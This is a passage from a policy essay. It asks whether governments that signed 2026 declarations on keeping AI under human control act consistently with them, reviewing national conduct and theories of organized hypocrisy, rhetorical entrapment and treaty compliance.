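Britain's spending is hard to sort into safety and growth. The latest Budget allocated another £500 million to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the previous Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office, which gave no separate figure for testing. For growth, the government had accepted a plan in January 2025 to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. It later promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. The texts that Britain signed allow it to build all of this capacity.

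The larger gap is that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That goodwill looked unreliable in September, when Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It would have been Anthropic's second refusal within a month. AISI did later evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had not refused all access, but access was still the company's choice.

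*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British protection against AI risks. The missing measures include statutory access to models, controls on training and internal use, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop. These are close to the minimum a government would need to keep humans in control of a system that a private company was building.

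Some of Britain's conduct fits its promises. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Burnham had the institute publish a letter that makes his own government's position look worse. He has offered its expertise to other countries, and it was due to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee responsible for both unlocking the opportunities of AI and managing it safely. Because the same ministers will have to discuss both, it will be harder to separate the two by giving them to different departments, which Brunsson would call decoupling.

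The principle that humans must always retain control fails the four-part test on definiteness, and on 5 December it was only five days old, too recent for any gap to count as lasting. Critics have a better case with the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the Labour government said it would seek to legislate to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, Britain has no such law. Burnham, who leads the same party, has indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026).

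Both that promise and the absence of an act are public knowledge. Whether this is organized hypocrisy depends on why the delay has lasted. It would count if ministers kept promising the bill to voters who worry about AI while holding it back to please investors. The delay could instead reflect a change of policy that hasn't been clearly announced, or ordinary slowness during a change of prime minister. "Unresolved" seems the right verdict, but of all the cases here, this one comes closest to meeting the test for organized hypocrisy.

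### The United States

"Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Federal policy has largely reflected that view. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, recommended lighter regulation and faster permits for data centers. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to use its supercomputers and datasets to build an AI platform for scientific research, called the Genesis Mission. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to six senior officials that they strongly believed in keeping the country's competitive lead while guarding against serious security risks.

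On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The White House uses the term "superintelligence" loosely, so the name is not evidence of what the administration intends to build.

The US government has gone surprisingly far in restricting particular models. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at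 the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as de facto licensing.

The Trump administration denounces AI regulation but has taken models off the market, which no signer of the Call for Control has publicly done. This is the reverse of Brunsson's inconsistency, since the administration talks of freedom while restraining the industry. It may support his suggestion that talking in one direction makes it easier to act in the other, because few people would suspect Trump of wanting to stifle the industry.

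This shouldn't be counted as a commitment to human control, though. Export controls govern who may use a technology, and the models returned within three weeks. A U.S. Senate letter (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House had reined in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the access framework. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are checking for loss of control or mainly for useful cyberweapons.

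The clearest slowdown in September came from companies. ABC News reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had announced a precautionary slowdown and that Sam Altman had said OpenAI was also easing its development. At about the same time, Trump was playing down the need to slow down. His government neither ordered nor wanted the companies' restraint, so it deserves little credit for it.

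Military use strains the idea of human control more than any commercial product does. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

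A thousand targets a day is more than one every ninety seconds. Many officers can review targets at once, and a person may well have approved every strike, but human control was a formality if each officer had only moments to look. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the word "appropriate" makes a breach very hard to prove. Nothing public suggests that either country has gone against the Lima statement on nuclear weapons by handing the decision to use them to a machine.

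This leaves the United States little to be hypocritical about. It has openly refused the main international texts, so it fails the first part of the test for those. Trump signed the September accord, but it fails the second part because companies define their own controls. A stronger charge of hypocrisy would need a specific broken commitment, for example if the White House shielded a company that had refused every audit. Critics would do better to call American policy dangerous, which may be true, than hypocritical.

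### China

At the White House, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility "to develop and manage AI for good" as well as to keep its development under human control, as quoted by ABC News. Most headlines used only a phrase from that sentence. He mentioned development first, and Chinese policy has been consistent with that for years. A 2017 state plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. In early 2025, state investors also set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan.

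These plans are about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and offices. They don't set superintelligence as a target, but some Chinese companies do. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual technology conference that human-level AI was only a starting point and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

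The government evidently permits this, which alone would put China in breach of a taboo that covered permitting superintelligence as well as building it. It doesn't breach the norm that Xi endorsed, since Wu never said that Alibaba's system would be uncontrollable.

Chinese rules on released AI are stricter than American ones in some respects. Since August 2023, generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules control what chatbots say about politics more than what a very capable system might do. They also exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they would not apply to a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally. A governance framework issued under the cyberspace regulator's guidance in September 2025 discusses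 loss of human control, but compliance is voluntary.

In October 2026 China drafted export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology already made public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict who can obtain a technology but would not stop a Chinese laboratory from building anything, so it neither fulfills nor breaks Xi's promise.

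In April 2025, Xi urged the Communist Party's Politburo to make China self-reliant in advanced chips and software, and also told it that AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable. So he doesn't reserve his calls for control for foreign audiences. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told ABC News that China and the United States both want to avoid a catastrophe but have professed the value of AI for competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Both governments seem to have conflicting aims, and neither has to be insincere for that to be true.

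China therefore passes the first part of the test. It does not do well on the second because its pledge is too loose. No public evidence shows that China has breached the pledge, but that does not rule out a breach. Chinese laboratories and ministries disclose less than their Western counterparts, so outsiders would have more trouble finding one.

### France and the European Union

The European Union has gone further than the other governments discussed here in writing its promises into law. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with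 fines in August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

That covers much of what von der Leyen asked for when she signed the Call, and the European Union had adopted the law two years earlier.

But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products would wait until August 2028. The Commission argued that technical standards were not ready. If that was the reason, the delay would count as a plain failure under the four-part test. But the delay also suited large European companies that had lobbied for a pause. Either way, the proposal kept the safety duties for the most capable models, which are the ones relevant to the Call.

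At a summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centers for training models. Macron also announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. Europe is openly trying to catch up. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) links to a story in which a European Union envoy gives Europe 12 to 18 months to do so.

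France was not an original signer of the Call for Control, so its conduct is more fairly compared with the Paris Call. In the version published by the Élysée, the first sentence affirms a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence that is safe, secure, useful". A French investment drive therefore does what that sentence recommends, and critics who cite the data centers as proof of bad faith have probably overlooked it.

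An episode from November 2023 is more awkward for France. Soon after signing the Bletchley Declaration that month, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the draft AI Act and proposed codes of conduct that companies would apply to themselves. This was not a breach either, because the declaration did not commit them to regulate. But it suggests that signing a warning about AI's risks did little, in the first few weeks, to change what the three governments wanted from the law. Binding rules passed despite their opposition.

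Neither France nor the European Union meets the four-part test. But the Act leaves a large gap by exempting systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, where a government would be most tempted to accept a risky model.

### The United Arab Emirates and Norway

The deputy prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is on the list of signers published by the President of Finland. Sixteen months before he signed, his country and the United States announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company, has also invested in OpenAI and xAI.

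Sheikh Abdullah is also the foreign minister. In 2025 his brother, Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser, chaired both G42 and MGX. One part of the state signs the call for control and another supplies the computers, which looks like Brunsson's division of labor between departments, though the brothers very likely know about each other's work.

Even so, the Emirates do not meet the third part of the test, because a five-gigawatt campus can be used to train a well-tested model as easily as an untested one. It would be a breach if, for example, G42 released a powerful model of its own without independent evaluation and the government defended it. The campus would still make a future taboo on superintelligence easier for the Emirates to break and more expensive to join. A government that has borrowed or spent tens of billions on computing capacity will want to use it.

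Norway, which launched the Call with Finland, has no frontier laboratory to restrain, so good behavior requires little sacrifice. Its conduct has still matched its words. Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). This diplomatic effort takes staff time, though it costs Norwegian companies nothing.

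Prime Minister Støre has likened AI executives to arms makers, but Norway's sovereign wealth fund collects dividends from companies that sell the chips and fund the models. The fund was worth more than 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion) at the end of 2025, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet were among its largest holdings.

In his defense, the fund buys small stakes in thousands of companies, and selling its Nvidia shares would hardly slow any training run. Its manager has also asked companies to develop AI responsibly. Still, Norway has used the fund to express norms before, by excluding companies that make nuclear weapons or cluster munitions. It has no similar rule for companies that build AI they cannot control. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that they could force the fund to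 sell large technology companies. That dispute was about business connected to Israel, not AI safety, but it shows how expensive it would be for Norway to use the fund to express norms about AI.

Owning shares does not violate the Call, so Norway is not practicing organized hypocrisy. A rule for the fund would be a good test of whether Støre's government is willing to pay for the norm it promotes, since most of its other contributions have been speeches and meetings.

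### What public records cannot show

The timing weakens nearly all of this evidence. Most of the large investments date from 2025, but the firmest declarations date from September to November 2026. The relevant evidence would be decisions made since then, including decisions to continue with earlier plans, and only 75 days passed between the launch of the Call and 5 December. Britain's Budget money falls in or near that period. The Abu Dhabi campus and the European gigafactories fall outside it, although every new contract for them will count as relevant evidence.

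Classified work is a larger gap in the public record. Public budgets can show that the Pentagon buys AI from four companies, but not what its intelligence agencies use the models for. Chinese military programs are even harder to see. Outsiders have almost no way to check, for example, whether either country is keeping to the Lima statement.

Restraint also leaves few records, so Philpott's criticism of Krasner applies here. The American withdrawal of two models in June is unusual because a company had already released them, so their removal was publicly visible.

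Motive is the hardest thing to establish, even when the conduct is public. Burnham may have published the AISI letter because it frightened him, because he wanted support for the Manchester Compact, or both. But if Britain later allows a company to build a system that nobody can control, ministers won't be able to argue that their own experts never warned them, because the letter is public.

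## Theories of when a professed norm binds and when it gives cover

When a government makes a promise it doesn't mean, some theorists expect the people who heard it to hold the government to it, while others expect them to relax and turn their attention elsewhere. Most of these theories come from studies of constitutions, human rights, schools and European integration, so anyone applying them to AI has to check which of their assumptions still hold.

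### The argument for binding

The binding hypothesis depends on a chain of four claims:

1. A government that argues in public has to give reasons that don't sound purely selfish.
2. Once it has given a reason, it pays a price for acting against it.
3. Critics can use that price to win concessions.
4. Concessions build up until compliance becomes routine.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster is the main source for the claim that speakers are constrained when they have to hide selfish reasons, an effect he calls the civilizing force of hypocrisy. Elster noted in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* that large parties want majority voting because it favors them, but defend it in public as a source of stable government, while small parties want proportional elections and talk about broad representation. He developed the point in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent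 Assemblies* (2000), where he wrote that even "purely self-interested" actors may have to adopt the language of impartial argument (quoted in Damele, *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes*). A speaker who does this has to back a proposal that an impartial person could plausibly support, which will rarely be exactly the one that suits him best.

Elster argues that not all impartial argument is self-interest in disguise, because if nobody ever cared about the public interest, nobody would gain anything by appealing to it. As a counterexample to the cynical view, he cites Václav Havel's group, which chose proportional elections after the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, although majority voting would have let it sweep the first parliament.

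A better objection is that hypocrisy may change behavior through fear rather than argument. Elster compares the American convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789, which met in public. The Americans argued well and also bargained hard. The French speakers always appealed to the public interest, but many of them spoke and voted against their convictions. Radicals insisted on roll-call votes so they could circulate their opponents' names in Paris, which helped defeat the proposal to give the king an absolute veto. Hypocrisy had a civilizing effect here only if one approves of the result. Delegates to an AI summit face no similar threat from a crowd.

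James Madison thought secrecy had helped the American Constitutional Convention because delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to stand their ground. He considered this rigidity a defect, but for someone who wants a lasting taboo on superintelligence, it would be the main reason to favor public commitments.

### How the European Union talked itself into enlargement

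The most fully developed example of governments being held to their own words against their interests is the European Union's expansion into Central and Eastern Europe. Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* asks why the members opened membership talks when most of them had reasons to hold back. Of the twelve members in the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland expected to lose subsidies, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. The applicants had little leverage because most of them did 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the EU, while the whole region accounted for no more than about 5 percent of the members' trade.

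At first, the stronger side got what it wanted. In December 1991 the European Community concluded the first association agreements, which opened trade in industrial goods but kept protection for farming, textiles, coal and steel, the sectors where the applicants could compete. The agreements also described membership as the applicants' final objective, not the Community's.

But for more than thirty years the members had said something more generous. Their founding treaty let any European state apply, and Western leaders had regularly regretted the division of the continent. These statements had no consequences for them while the Soviet Union kept the East from applying. After 1989, the new Eastern governments began to quote the statements back. Jacques Delors, the president of the Commission, joined in, saying in August 1991 that it was no good making "fine speeches with a sob in your voice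 on Sunday" and opposing trade concessions on Monday.

France was blocking any commitment by the Community, but it felt obliged to support the hopes of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia in separate treaties with each. Hungary's prime minister then announced that he trusted the French president's word, which made it harder to break. In June 1992 the Commission sent the Lisbon summit a report that treated Eastern membership almost as an agreed goal. The members had not agreed to it, but none disputed the report. A year later in Copenhagen, they declared that the associated countries "shall become members". Each later step looked like a consequence of that declaration. Talks with the first five countries began in March 1998. Eight of the ten associated countries joined in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007.

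The reluctant governments had few good replies. They couldn't reject the idea of a Europe open to all its democracies, because their own membership rested on it. They could question the motives of Margaret Thatcher, who seemed to want a larger Community in order to weaken it, but attacking Havel would have been hopeless. They could say, correctly, that the applicants weren't ready, but nobody was proposing to admit them at once. When France, Belgium and Italy argued in 1997 that the Union should reform its institutions first, they were careful to add that they weren't trying to block anyone.

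In Schimmelfennig's account, opponents of EU enlargement stopped objecting to it and fought over its costs instead, though he doesn't claim that anyone changed their mind. Leaders barely discussed the principle of accession but found minor trade concessions very hard to settle. A restraint norm wouldn't need to change minds either, because a minister who privately wants superintelligence poses little danger if they can't find an acceptable way to ask for the money.

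The evidence for entrapment is weaker than the story suggests, because it is largely an absence of objections. Schimmelfennig admits that he cannot show directly that concern for credibility drove the decision. His best evidence about motives is a memoir by an adviser to President François Mitterrand, who reported that Mitterrand felt morally awkward about resisting. The reluctant governments also found it easier to agree because they expected the burdens to come much later. The same is true of a pledge about superintelligence, at least for governments that think superintelligence is decades away. Those that expect it in three years have more reason to examine the terms closely.

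The larger problem is that entrapment needs a community. The political scientist Thomas Risse, as reported in Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, argues that such appeals succeed only if the opponents see the EU as a club of liberal democracies and themselves as members. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (2024), Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues found that the theory still held up well after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but warned that populist and non-liberal competitors make its limits more important. Norway and the Netherlands may fear for their standing among the countries that signed the Paris Call, but it is hard to see why the United States or China would.

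### Cornering an opponent who doesn't share your values

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson dropped the requirement of a shared community in their 2007 article *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*. In their account of rhetorical coercion, a speaker makes a claim in front of a public whose support the opponent needs. The opponent loses when he has no reply left that this public would accept. It doesn't matter what he believes or whether he feels ashamed.

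Their main case is the Druze, an Arab minority in Israel whose men the army has drafted since the 1950s. Druze activists argued that people who carry the burdens of citizenship deserve its benefits. Jewish leaders had long linked military service to citizenship themselves, so they could not easily answer and had to give ground. But in 2018 Israel's parliament passed a law defining the country as the nation-state of the Jewish people, despite large protests in which the Druze made much the same argument. By then, the government could appeal to a majority that cared more about something else, which suggests that an opponent who looks cornered may be able to escape by appealing to a different audience.

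This is a serious weakness in the AI case, because a government that can't defend a dangerous project to people worried about safety can always defend it to people worried about China or, in Beijing, to people worried about America.

### From concessions to habit

Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink described how concessions might turn into compliance in *The Power of Human Rights*, their 1999 study of eleven countries. In their spiral model, a government represses its opponents, and activists report the repression to allies abroad. The government denies that outsiders have any right to complain. When the pressure begins to hurt, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners or inviting a delegation. These concessions are not very sincere, but by this stage the government is disputing the facts rather than the norm. Activists at home use the opening to organize. Later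 the government ratifies treaties, changes its laws and sets up complaints procedures, and eventually officials follow the rules out of habit.

*The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, a 2013 sequel, concedes that the original model said too little about how governments move from changing the law to changing their conduct. It argues that democracies are more likely to make this step than dictatorships, and that governments in control of their territory are more likely to make it than those that are not. It also helps if the people who make the promise control the people who have to keep it. A government must also be vulnerable to pressure, either because it needs money or trade from its critics or because it wants their approval.

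The sequel has chapters on American torture after 2001 and on China's resistance to human rights pressure. Both governments were hard to influence because they depended so little on their critics, and they are also the two that matter most for superintelligence. The original model assumed that activists can find victims and tell their stories, but a secret training run has no victims until something goes wrong.

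### The argument for cover

The cover hypothesis, by contrast, assumes that the audience takes good faith for granted and avoids checking. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations often survive by looking the way people expect, whether or not this helps them do their work. A school has certified teachers, grades and a curriculum, but it inspects teaching much less closely, because inspection might reveal that the formal structure has little to do with what children learn. On this account, a country might found an AI safety institute because modern countries are expected to have one, just as they are expected to have a central bank.

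A policy adopted for show may later be put into practice. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-Communist country that had adopted a budgeting system for show and hired people to run it. Those people believed in the system, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it. An AI safety institute set up for show might develop in the same way, since people who apply to work on AI safety usually care about it.

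If policy and practice are unrelated, a declaration has no effect on AI development, so it doesn't quite give cover either. In his early work, Nils Brunsson suggested only that talk might ease action in the opposite direction. In his 2003 chapter *Organized Hypocrisy*, he went further and argued that talk in one direction makes matching action less likely. People who want something accept words as a partial substitute, which leaves the organization freer to act in other people's interests. A pledge should therefore increase restraint if endorsement binds, have roughly no effect if words and deeds are decoupled, and reduce restraint if Brunsson is right.

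Brunsson's claim holds only if people want a fixed amount of reassurance, and they may not. A voter who had never worried about humans losing control of AI might start to worry when the prime minister announces that it could happen, and then expect him to act.

### Why a torturer might sign a treaty against torture

In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argue that some dictators sign to frighten their opponents. The convention requires its members to prosecute or extradite torturers, which poses little threat to a dictator until he loses power. By signing and then torturing anyway, he shows that he expects to stay in office and will do whatever that takes. The opposition sees this and reduces its efforts.

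A simplified version of their model shows why the signature carries information. Let *B* be what the dictator gains from a discouraged opposition, *K* the penalty he faces if he signs and later falls, and *p* the chance that he falls. Signing is worthwhile when

*B* > *pK*.

Suppose *B* is 3 and *K* is 10. A ruthless dictator with a 10 percent chance of falling expects to lose 1, which is less than *B*, and signs. A weaker one with a 50 percent chance expects to lose 5 and doesn't sign, so the opposition can tell them apart. If *K* were zero, both would sign and the opposition couldn't distinguish them by their signatures.

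The UN Convention Against Torture gives cover only because it has some force, though that force comes late and applies to the leader personally rather than to the policy. James Vreeland had proposed a less sinister explanation in 2008, which is that dictators who tolerate opposition parties sign the treaty as a small concession to them.

Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call exposes a former leader to prosecution, so *K* is close to zero and signing them can't send this kind of signal. The AI pledges are therefore less useful to a cynical signatory than the torture convention, but also less risky. A treaty that made ministers personally liable for approving an uncontrollable system would be more useful to such a signatory, and riskier.

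### Soft law that leads somewhere and soft law that doesn't

It is hard to find published work that applies the term "organized hypocrisy" to AI declarations. *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, a 2026 paper by the Yale philosopher Luciano Floridi on the research site SSRN, comes close without using the term. It divides soft law, meaning rules with no legal force, into two kinds. Iterative soft law prepares the way for binding rules, as decades of voluntary data protection principles did for European privacy law. Substitutive soft law takes the place of binding rules.

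Floridi suggests looking for four features while diplomats are still drafting:

- a sunset clause or a date for review
- a stated aim of preparing a binding text, with a timetable
- particular duties for identifiable actors
- some duty to monitor or report

A text with none of these four is almost certainly substitutive, though having all four doesn't guarantee that a text will lead to anything. He judges the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summit texts substitutive. He makes a partial exception for the OECD's AI principles because OECD members already had a system for reviewing one another.

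In Floridi's account of cover, people who don't follow AI policy see summits and signatures and reasonably assume that someone is in charge. Campaigners know better, but they spend their limited time on advisory panels and drafts, and when they demand a law, ministers reply that governance is already in progress. Repetition makes this worse. Floridi compares it to the boy who cried wolf, except that the wolf is real every time and the villagers stay home because they have learned that nobody will act on the warning.

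The Paris Call of November 2026 does better on Floridi's test than the summit texts he examined, because it assigns some particular duties. But it has no timetable for a binding agreement, so it falls somewhere between substitutive and iterative, where the test isn't much help. A text can also be substitutive in one jurisdiction and iterative in another, since a declaration that American officials ignore may still give European lawmakers something to build on.

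Floridi's history of the technology industry gives some support both to the view that professed norms provide cover and to the view that they eventually bind. He says that about fifteen years of corporate codes and ethics boards changed very little, and adds with regret that he advised or sat on several of these initiatives. But binding European laws followed, so the cover did not last. That is consistent with the binding hypothesis, although Floridi credits a powerful regulator and doubts that the world has one for AI. He accepts that his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely.

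### Hypocrisy as a tool of leading powers

In her 2009 article *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Martha Finnemore argued that a dominant state has to profess principles to get others to accept its leadership, and that no state with worldwide interests can always live up to them. Some hypocrisy lets it keep both its principles and its interests, but too much makes other states stop believing it and stop following it.

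Henry Farrell and Finnemore applied this to leaked American secrets in their 2013 article *The End of Hypocrisy*. Most governments had already assumed that the United States spied on its friends and broke into foreign networks while lecturing China for doing the same. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, made this much harder for them to ignore. Farrell and Finnemore thought that Washington would have to change either its conduct or its rhetoric to bring the two closer together.

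America's allies complained but mostly kept cooperating, so the penalty seems to have been smaller than the article implied. On AI, the Trump administration has largely chosen to change its rhetoric, so a leak would expose little hypocrisy. If Farrell and Finnemore are right, the administration has also given up some of the influence that the United States once gained by professing principles. China might benefit, since Xi Jinping now says what the signers of the Call for Control say.

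### When practice rewrites the norm

Both hypotheses assume that the norm stays the same while governments obey it or break it. Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI, and Hendrik Huelss challenge that assumption in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018). They argue that the people who design, test and operate weapons also make norms, because their routines establish what counts as appropriate.

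Air defense is the clearest case. For decades, militaries have used systems that can select and engage targets automatically, with an operator to approve or cancel the attack. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft. The operators supervising them had seconds to decide and were inclined to trust the machine. Bode and Tom Watts later argued that such systems had gradually made minimal human control seem normal. Meanwhile, diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade debating how much human control over weapons to require.

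If this happened to the principle that humans must control AI, no government would need to break it, because it would come to mean whatever developers already did. The control it requires could shrink from understanding a system to supervising it, and then to having an off switch. Critics would then find no gap between the principle and conduct. Bode's argument is harder to test than the others because, after twenty years, a norm that has weakened can look the same as one that was always vague.

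### Conditions under which endorsement should bind

Much of the disagreement among these theorists comes from the settings they studied. Schimmelfennig's governments had a written admission rule, partners they met constantly and a Commission that wanted enlargement. Meyer and Rowan's schools had hardly anyone looking into the classroom. Taken together, the theories imply that endorsement should bind a government to the extent that four conditions hold:

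1. The norm is definite, and no equally respectable norm excuses a breach.
2. The government needs something from an audience that would punish a breach.
3. Outsiders can find out what the government is doing.
4. Some officials have the job of upholding the norm and enough power to delay or stop a project.

Schimmelfennig thinks definite norms matter because vague ones are easy to reinterpret, and Bode's work suggests that vague norms also drift. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that international documents habitually pair the risks of AI with its opportunities and present its arrival as inevitable. A government accused of recklessness can therefore cite the opportunities described in the same document. A taboo on superintelligence would need a text that doesn't also promise benefits from it. Floridi thinks that narrow agreements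 of this sort, on catastrophic risks that rivals both fear, are more feasible than general frameworks.

People may condemn a hypocrite for breaking a norm they don't share. *The function of hypocrisy norms* (2025) gives the example of a conservative Hungarian politician caught at a gay orgy. His harshest critics were leftists who had no objection to such parties but objected to the mismatch between his conduct and his professed values. A government that breaks an AI pledge could likewise face attacks from people who never wanted the pledge. But *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse*, in The MIT Press Reader, warns that charges of hypocrisy lose their power when people make them over every slight inconsistency. Calling each new data center a betrayal of the Call for Control would probably weaken the accusation.

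To hold a government to a norm it professes, the audience also needs leverage over that government. Natorski found that states keep the final say over soft law on AI, from agenda-setting to implementation, even when companies and campaigners take part. Pressure therefore has to come from voters, allies and trading partners, who have real influence over Finland or Canada but much less over the two countries with the most capable models.

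The theories differ least on monitoring, since decoupling depends on people not looking and entrapment depends on somebody pointing out the inconsistency. But monitoring isn't enough to make a norm bind. Runtown's politicians dropped their school in full view, and inspectors who reported a forbidden training run to an audience that didn't mind would only document it.

The condition about officials is the hardest to judge, because the same office can be evidence for either hypothesis. The European Commission kept enlargement moving by writing membership into documents before the governments had agreed to it, and the budget staff Tilcsik studied turned a ritual into a working system. But on Brunsson's account, giving a norm its own department is a standard way to keep it out of the others. Britain's AI Security Institute, which still depends on companies' goodwill, could develop in either direction.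 Its first delay of a release that ministers wanted would be a useful sign that the norm binds.

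## Statistical studies of whether states keep their pledges

Researchers have tested theories like these by comparing large numbers of states that joined a treaty with states that didn't. Human rights treaties are a hard test for the binding hypothesis because a government that mistreats its own citizens does no direct harm to other states, so they have little reason to punish it.

### Human rights treaties

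Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, used yearly records for 166 countries between 1960 and 1999, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament. For torture, she scored each country from 1 (little or none) to 5 (widespread) using the US State Department's annual reports.

She distinguished compliance from effectiveness. A country complies with a treaty if its conduct meets the treaty's terms, but the treaty is effective only if the country behaves differently than it would have without it.

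Countries that had ratified the worldwide treaties had better compliance records than those that hadn't, though often only slightly. Those in the Convention Against Torture had an average torture score of 2.70, where lower is better, against 2.76 for those outside it. In Africa and the Americas, countries that had ratified a regional treaty banning torture had worse scores than their neighbors that hadn't. Ratification was also nearly as common among the worst offenders. About 50 percent of countries had ratified the Genocide Convention in years when they had no recorded genocide or political mass killing, compared with 47 percent in years when such killing took between 64,000 and 128,000 lives. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer likewise report in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that states with very bad records ratify at rates similar to states with good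 ones.

Hathaway predicted each country's human rights score from its wealth, population, level of democracy, wars and previous year's score, then checked whether years of treaty membership made a difference. None of the worldwide treaties was associated with reliably better practice. Most showed no statistically significant relationship, and the two that did, on genocide and torture, were associated with worse practice than expected.

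Those two results are less reliable than they sound, because each appeared in only one version of the model. The genocide result appeared only when the model allowed for each country's fixed characteristics, and the torture result only when it didn't. The torture figures would look the same if countries that torture a lot were simply more inclined to ratify. A separate inter-American convention against torture was associated with more torture in both versions.

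Full democracies that ratified had better records than expected on genocide and on women's seats in parliament, but worse records on torture. Most of the good results disappeared when Hathaway included less fully democratic countries.

Her explanation is close to the cover hypothesis. Ratifying a treaty expresses a position, and where nobody checks on conduct, a government can be rewarded for the position alone and face less pressure to change. She did not claim that treaties cause abuse. Her data cover abuses but not protests or foreign criticism, so they can't show that the pressure fell.

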